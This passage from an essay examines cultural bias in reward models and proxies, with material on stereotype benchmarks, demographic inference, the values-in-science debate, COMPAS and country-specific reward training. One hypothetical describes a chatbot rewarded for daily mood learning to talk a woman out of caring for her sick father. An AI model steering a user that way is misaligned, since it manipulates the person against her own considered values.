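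They also compared the models with the users of EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas. Of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th for the users and about 6,600th on average for the models. The models disagreed with one another, with five putting "Unconditional love" first and one putting "Sports bra" first. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words.

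A low score for a single word or phrase has several possible explanations. A model could score "Black people" low as the greatest thing ever because it is an odd answer to that question, without penalising a history essay that mentions Black people. Also asking for the worst thing ever helps to distinguish between these explanations. In a search for low-scoring short answers, "Jews" was among one model's worst answers to both questions, which suggests that the model penalised the word whatever the question.

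An auditor with access to the raters' choices can also try to describe in plain language what those choices reward. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model propose rules that might explain the choices, such as "prefer the shorter answer", and keeps the rules that best reproduce them. "What's In My Human Feedback?" instead trains a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, has a language model describe those differences, and measures which ones predict the raters' choices.

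Such descriptions are easy to check with raters, but they can hide the same disagreements that a single score does. In the earlier example of blunt and tactful answers, the rule "prefer the blunt answer" would match 60% of all choices. An auditor who analyzed each community separately would find opposite rules. A rule may also predict choices without explaining them. If blunt answers are usually shorter, the raters may have cared only about length.

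### Bias scores that cancel or disagree

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and preference-trained language models, and examined five leading reward models in detail. One test used StereoSet, a collection of short passages with different endings. The model had to choose between an ending that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table's results for Skywork-8B, a popular model, are converted from the researchers' log-odds.

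| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Model preferred the ending against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

Opposite biases cancel out, so the overall figure looks almost perfectly neutral. All five models favoured gender stereotypes, and most avoided racial ones. A developer who reported only the total would miss both tendencies. The result for religion is uncertain because it is based on only 78 pairs.

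Tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. Winogender uses pairs of sentences about people at work that differ only in the pronoun. The model ArmoRM-8B chose "she" over "he" in 51% of pairs, which made it look the least biased of the five models. On StereoSet, it chose the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs, the highest rate of the five.

Both results may be right. A model that always preferred "he" for mechanics and "she" for nurses would choose each pronoun about half the time if the occupations were balanced. It would score as neutral on the pronoun test while following every stereotype. The average size of the gap per occupation could reveal this. For ArmoRM-8B it was 0.002, but each reward model has its own scale, so that isn't necessarily small.

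A model that avoids stereotypes can also choose less relevant text. InternLM2-7B looked best on the overall StereoSet comparison, preferring the ending against the stereotype in 59% of pairs. But when the alternative to the stereotype was an irrelevant sentence, it chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. The other four models preferred the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. When explicitly asked for a continuation, it behaved much like the others and favoured stereotypes overall.

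Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on RewardBench, a general test of quality. Across 24 models, a higher RewardBench score correlated with better recognition of safe and moral answers (a rank correlation of 0.80) and with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, though this could be due to chance. The links with race and religion disappeared in comparisons of models built on the same family of base models, so the choice of base model may matter more than the rank.

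### Missing group data and borrowed benchmarks

Most of these steps require data on who belongs to which group, which many organisations don't record. The Danish benefits authority, for instance, told Amnesty that it held no such data. The playbook suggests estimating race from surnames and addresses if necessary, but Jacobs and Wallach think that inferring such traits is likely to cause harm even when done carefully.

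The estimates can also hide a disparity. Suppose two equally large groups have acceptance rates of 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, and the auditor guesses the right group for 80% of people in each. If the mistakes are unrelated to acceptance, the rates will appear to be 47% and 38%, a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule.

But the mistakes are often related to acceptance. If the auditor and the model both use postcodes, people from A who live in B's district will tend to get low scores and be counted as B, which can exaggerate the gap. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that estimates of some kinds of disparity can stay wrong however much data the auditor collects, even when they use exact probabilities of group membership instead of single guesses. A safer option is for a trusted body to match the records and release only totals, as Statistics Netherlands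 did for the Dutch students.

A benchmark is a proxy too, because it replaces a construct such as fairness or moral judgement with answers to a fixed set of questions. Its results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Of the five models Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested, the one with the highest RewardBench score chose the acceptable action only 39% of the time on one set of pairs about everyday morality. When they reworded the prompt to include an explicit instruction, it did so 99.6% of the time.

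An auditor should therefore apply the first two steps to the benchmark too, by writing down what it is supposed to measure and checking whether it measures the same thing in each community. Ghazaryan and Dönmez acknowledge that their datasets are in English and reflect the social norms of their sources. A model could do well on all of them and still favour a stereotype that is common in Lagos or Jakarta but missing from the datasets.

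## Whether a proxy can be free of local values

Developers can repair a benchmark that misses stereotypes common in Lagos, but someone still has to choose which stereotypes to add. Some philosophers think that nobody can make choices like this without applying values. Put together from several of their works, the argument against value-free proxies runs:

1. Every proxy is sometimes wrong about the thing it replaces.
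2. Whoever chooses a proxy therefore has to decide which mistakes matter more, and that is a value judgement.
3. Constructs such as merit, well-being and helpfulness already contain judgements about what is good.
4. So nobody can choose a proxy without applying values.
5. People learn their values somewhere in particular, so every proxy carries local values.

### Which mistakes matter more

The point about mistakes goes back to Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

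The Dutch student grants make this easy to put into numbers. A student who falsely claims to have left home costs the state about €2,400 a year. Suppose a pointless visit to an honest student does harm worth €300. If a visit would stop a year of fraud, it is worthwhile when the chance of fraud, p, satisfies

p × 2,400 > (1 − p) × 300,

which means a p above 11%. Someone who thinks the intrusion is as bad as the fraud would wait until p is above 50%. No amount of data about students can show which of them is right.

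Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, finds a similar choice behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of COMPAS and found that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Researchers then proved that a tool generally cannot meet three plausible standards of fairness at once: a given score should mean the same thing in every group, and groups should have equal rates of people wrongly flagged as future reoffenders and equal rates of reoffenders missed.

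| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores, of whom 60% reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Low scores, of whom 20% reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| High scores among people who don't reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low scores among people who reoffend | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A high score means the same thing in groups A and B, but a harmless person from A is more than twice as likely to get one. To equalise that risk, the designer would have to let the same score mean different things in the two groups. Johnson argues that people who want equal false alarm rates are making Rudner's argument, because they think a false alarm does especially serious harm to black defendants.

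In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extends the argument to choices researchers make before they have a result. In tests of whether a chemical such as dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. A larger experiment can reduce both kinds of error, but in any given experiment someone has to choose the balance between them.

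### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test makes it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might satisfy a vet inoculating a monkey but not a doctor inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, but reporting the probability lets each weigh the risk. In the grant example, an analyst could report a 20% chance of fraud and let elected politicians decide whether that justifies a visit.

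Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must again judge that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

Jeffrey's approach does remove some value judgements from modelling. If four of five similar patients will need $1,000 of care and the fifth will need $16,000, a model that minimises squared error predicts the mean, $4,000, for each, while one that minimises absolute error predicts the median, $1,000. Choosing between these models requires a judgement about how much worse a large error is than a small one. A model that outputs an 80% chance of $1,000 and a 20% chance of $16,000 doesn't require that judgement.

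A proxy can't avoid the choices people made when they created the records it is based on. A Danish caseworker who has to classify a divorced couple living on two floors of one building may consider which mistake would be worse. A model trained on her and her colleagues' records estimates the chance that a caseworker would call a couple cohabiting. Politicians who read the estimate can't undo hundreds of such decisions. Douglas makes this point about science in general, where researchers take risks that public decision-makers never see. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

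Jeffrey's division of labour also needs a person to make the final decision. Johnson points out that most machine learning programs go beyond estimating probabilities and classify new cases automatically. A reward model fits this division especially badly, because its score goes straight into training and the chatbot has to give either the blunt answer or the tactful one.

### Constructs that contain a judgement

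In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls the empirical claim "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" a *mixed claim*, because the definition of one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. Choosing one of these definitions means taking a view about what makes a life go well. Scientists would still have to make this kind of value judgement even if Jeffrey were right that they should only report probabilities.

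Suppose caring for a sick father makes a woman miserable most days but more satisfied with her life. A chatbot rewarded for improving her daily mood might learn to talk her out of caring for him, but one rewarded for her life satisfaction would have no reason to.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science whom Alexandrova discusses, thought that social scientists could keep values and facts apart by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. They *appraise* when they endorse a standard, and *estimate* when they judge how far something meets a given standard. On this view, once someone has defined well-being as life satisfaction, whether commuters have less of it is a factual question that even a researcher who rejects the definition can answer.

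Nagel's distinction explains how a mixed claim can be objectively true under a stated definition. But someone still has to choose the definition, and that choice is easy to forget with proxies. For example, developers call a reward model's output "helpfulness" rather than "what these raters preferred under these instructions".

Some constructs contain no value judgement. Jeffrey mentions the height of a column of mercury, which reliably indicates temperature within a certain range. It works the same way in Monrovia and Paris, so it isn't culturally loaded. A hospital that uses the thermometer still has to decide what temperature calls for treatment. A proxy can therefore be free of cultural loading even if acting on it always requires applying values.

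### Accuracy and simplicity

Johnson argues that the scientific standards a developer might use to choose between models, such as accuracy and simplicity, can also carry social values. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that the dose for women was nearly twice what it should have been. Johnson thinks researchers' preference for a simple theory led them to treat men as the standard case, as their society did. She compares simplicity to a postcode because both can look neutral while acting as a proxy for something else, which in the case of Ambien was existing injustice.

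The Ambien case doesn't quite establish this. The single dose was wrong for women, so a concern for accuracy would have been enough to reject it. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, also thinks Johnson's argument is too quick, because accuracy can give engineers a good reason to prefer simple models. Learning theorists have proved that the model that best fits the training data will probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best model in the set it was chosen from, provided that the set is sufficiently limited and there is enough data.

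Sterkenburg's example is an early neural network that read handwritten digits. Its designers simplified it using knowledge about images rather than a view about society. They relied on the fact that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere.

Even so, Sterkenburg agrees that developers can't avoid choices that go beyond the evidence. The same designers had the network minimise squared error because their training method couldn't work with a plain count of mistakes. They chose it for convenience, which is hardly a political value, but the evidence didn't require that choice.

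The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. If a developer trains a model in community A and then uses it in community B, the proof's guarantee no longer holds, however good the reasons for the model's design.

### Is being local a fault?

Even if people can't choose a proxy without applying values, those values may still be right and may not be local. Universalists think that some standards are right for everyone, wherever people first accepted them. Suppose a reward model gives low scores to answers that tell a man he may take his wife's wages. Its raters learned their standard in a particular culture, but that doesn't make it mistaken. Universalists still need a way to tell such standards from custom. Wide agreement isn't enough, since people in most countries seem to share a mistaken belief about how liars behave.

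Relativists think that a standard is right or wrong only relative to a community's way of life. A proxy for good manners could then be correct in one community and mistaken in another, so each would naturally need its own. But people can belong to several communities at once, and it is unclear whose standards would apply to, for example, a Turkish trade unionist in Berlin. If a community's majority decides what is right there, anyone who campaigns against the majority is wrong by definition. Relativism also gives outsiders no neutral ground for objecting to a community whose standards require it to impose them on others.

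The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's *value pluralism* differs from both. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) summarises it as the view that conflicting values can each be valid without a single universal ranking. A pluralist can say that honesty and tact are valuable everywhere and that two communities can reasonably balance them differently.

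Values are sometimes called local only because not everyone shares them. Secular people live in almost every country, so a reward model that favours secular answers doesn't apply the standard of any one place. A believer in the raters' own country has as much reason to object as a believer abroad. Their objection is that someone else chose the standard for them, and using raters from another country wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

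Gabriel (2020), whom Ali and colleagues cite, argues that the central problem is finding fair processes for deciding whose values matter. Alexandrova takes a similar approach to well-being in the post *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, arguing that the legitimacy of the science depends on openness and on including the relevant parties, not on getting well-being "right". She wants researchers to uncover the value assumptions in their measures, check whether those assumptions hold up across disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. For example, if commuters do worse on feelings, satisfaction and flourishing, people who define well-being differently can still accept that commuters have less of it.

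Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, like those that oversee research on human subjects.

A fair procedure also carries values. Someone has to decide who takes part, and a community that leaves such matters to its elders may reject equal votes. A majority vote could also produce the same blunt chatbot as before. But a vote gives even the losing side a say, which they don't have when a developer settles the matter by choosing a data set.

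### When people adopt the measure as their goal

Consulting people is less useful if the proxy has already changed what they want. Nguyen (2024), whose work Neth discusses, calls this *value capture*, in which people adopt a simplified measure as their own goal. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count. Value capture changes the goal itself, unlike Goodhart's law, which describes a measure that stops tracking a goal.

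Value capture could make a culturally loaded proxy look sound. Suppose young people in B learn to hold an interviewer's gaze to get jobs, then come to believe that honest people do this and teach their children the same. The gap between A and B closes, people in B endorse the measure, and an auditor finds no cultural loading. B has adopted A's custom, but the camera is no better at detecting dishonesty than before.

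Adopting a measure can also do some good. Neth points out that proxies help people make decisions when their real values are too complicated to measure. The owner of the step counter may discover that she enjoys walking. She would still stop if her knees began to hurt, which is one sign that the measure hasn't replaced her own values.

### A reward for each country

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models for Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They took each country's users from PRISM, the collection of rated chatbot conversations, and compared their choices with the scores of an existing "global" reward model. Their method, SCPO, keeps mainly the pairs on which the users and the global model disagreed. It then gives each pair a weight of

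min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1),

where r is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair counts for 37% of its normal weight if the global model scored the rejected answer one point higher, and for 5% if it scored it three points higher. Oh and colleagues reason that small disagreements tend to reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be errors or extreme views.

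The table gives averages over the seven countries, using a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Reward model | Agreement with users on all pairs | Agreement where users and the global model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Trained on all of a country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on the disagreements, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
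| SCPO, after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO beat ordinary training by only 1.3 percentage points on average, though an untuned version gained almost seven points for Mexico. With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, the best version gained less than 0.2 points, and the versions that also filtered the data did worse than ordinary training.

Results looked better on national opinion surveys, where the similarity between the models' scores and people's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. But the test covered only four countries, which the researchers chose because SCPO had done best there, and the similarity for Australia fell slightly.

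Even after tuning, SCPO matched the global model's preference on 71% of the pairs where a country's users had disagreed with that model. Oh and colleagues regard this as balance, because they don't want a national model to learn harmful preferences. But their weights depend only on the size of the disagreement, so the method will give very little weight to a harmless local custom that the global model rates very low.

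Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, use national opinion more directly. They selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries' most common answers differ, and turned each country's most common answer into a norm. During training, a chatbot's answer earns +1 if it supports a relevant norm, −1 if it contradicts one and 0 if it is evasive or irrelevant. Separate training for Iraq raised the chatbot's similarity to Iraqi survey answers from 71 to 86 out of 100, compared with 75 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training for the United States raised similarity to American answers only from 74 to 77.

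### When a country stands in for a person

This reward uses the user's country as a proxy for the user's values. If 55% of a country's people hold a view, the reward penalises the chatbot for expressing the opposite view, held by the other 45%.

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and 60% of people want tact in one while 60% want bluntness in the other. A chatbot with one style for everybody satisfies half the people, and one that follows each country's majority satisfies 60%. But the other 40% in each country now get a style they dislike because of where they live. In a country where 95% want tact, nationality would be a far better guide to what a person wants. Nationality is therefore a culturally loaded proxy too, because how well it represents a person's values varies between communities.

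Language has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues used language as a proxy for culture in one of their tests. They accept that the two aren't equivalent, but call language a "practical and widely adopted proxy" and point to the lack of finer regional data. Oh and colleagues used only English data, so their Mexican reward model learned from Mexicans who were willing to chat with an AI in English.

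Dividing people into other groups may not help much. Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to questions about gender. When several people rated the same answer, their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Agreement about toxicity was also low within groups, ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among black participants on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness or different ways of using a five-point scale, but a group average would also hide any real dissent.

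Oh and colleagues acknowledge that countries aren't uniform and that national averages can hide minorities. They defend working with groups because a system that adapts to individuals can have a good average score and still serve one population badly. They add that researchers have tested such systems mostly on synthetic or image data and have rarely reported results by population. A defender could also point out that many people who don't get a national model will get the global one, which has its own biases.

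This is a good reason to measure results by country, but a weaker one for letting a country's majority decide what a particular person hears. A developer could use the national model as a starting point and let users change it, so that someone in Santiago who asks for blunt answers gets them. Another option, which Oh and colleagues take from Sorensen and colleagues (2024), is an "Overton" model that presents several perspectives in its answer. This doesn't require guessing who is asking, but developers still have to choose which perspectives to include.
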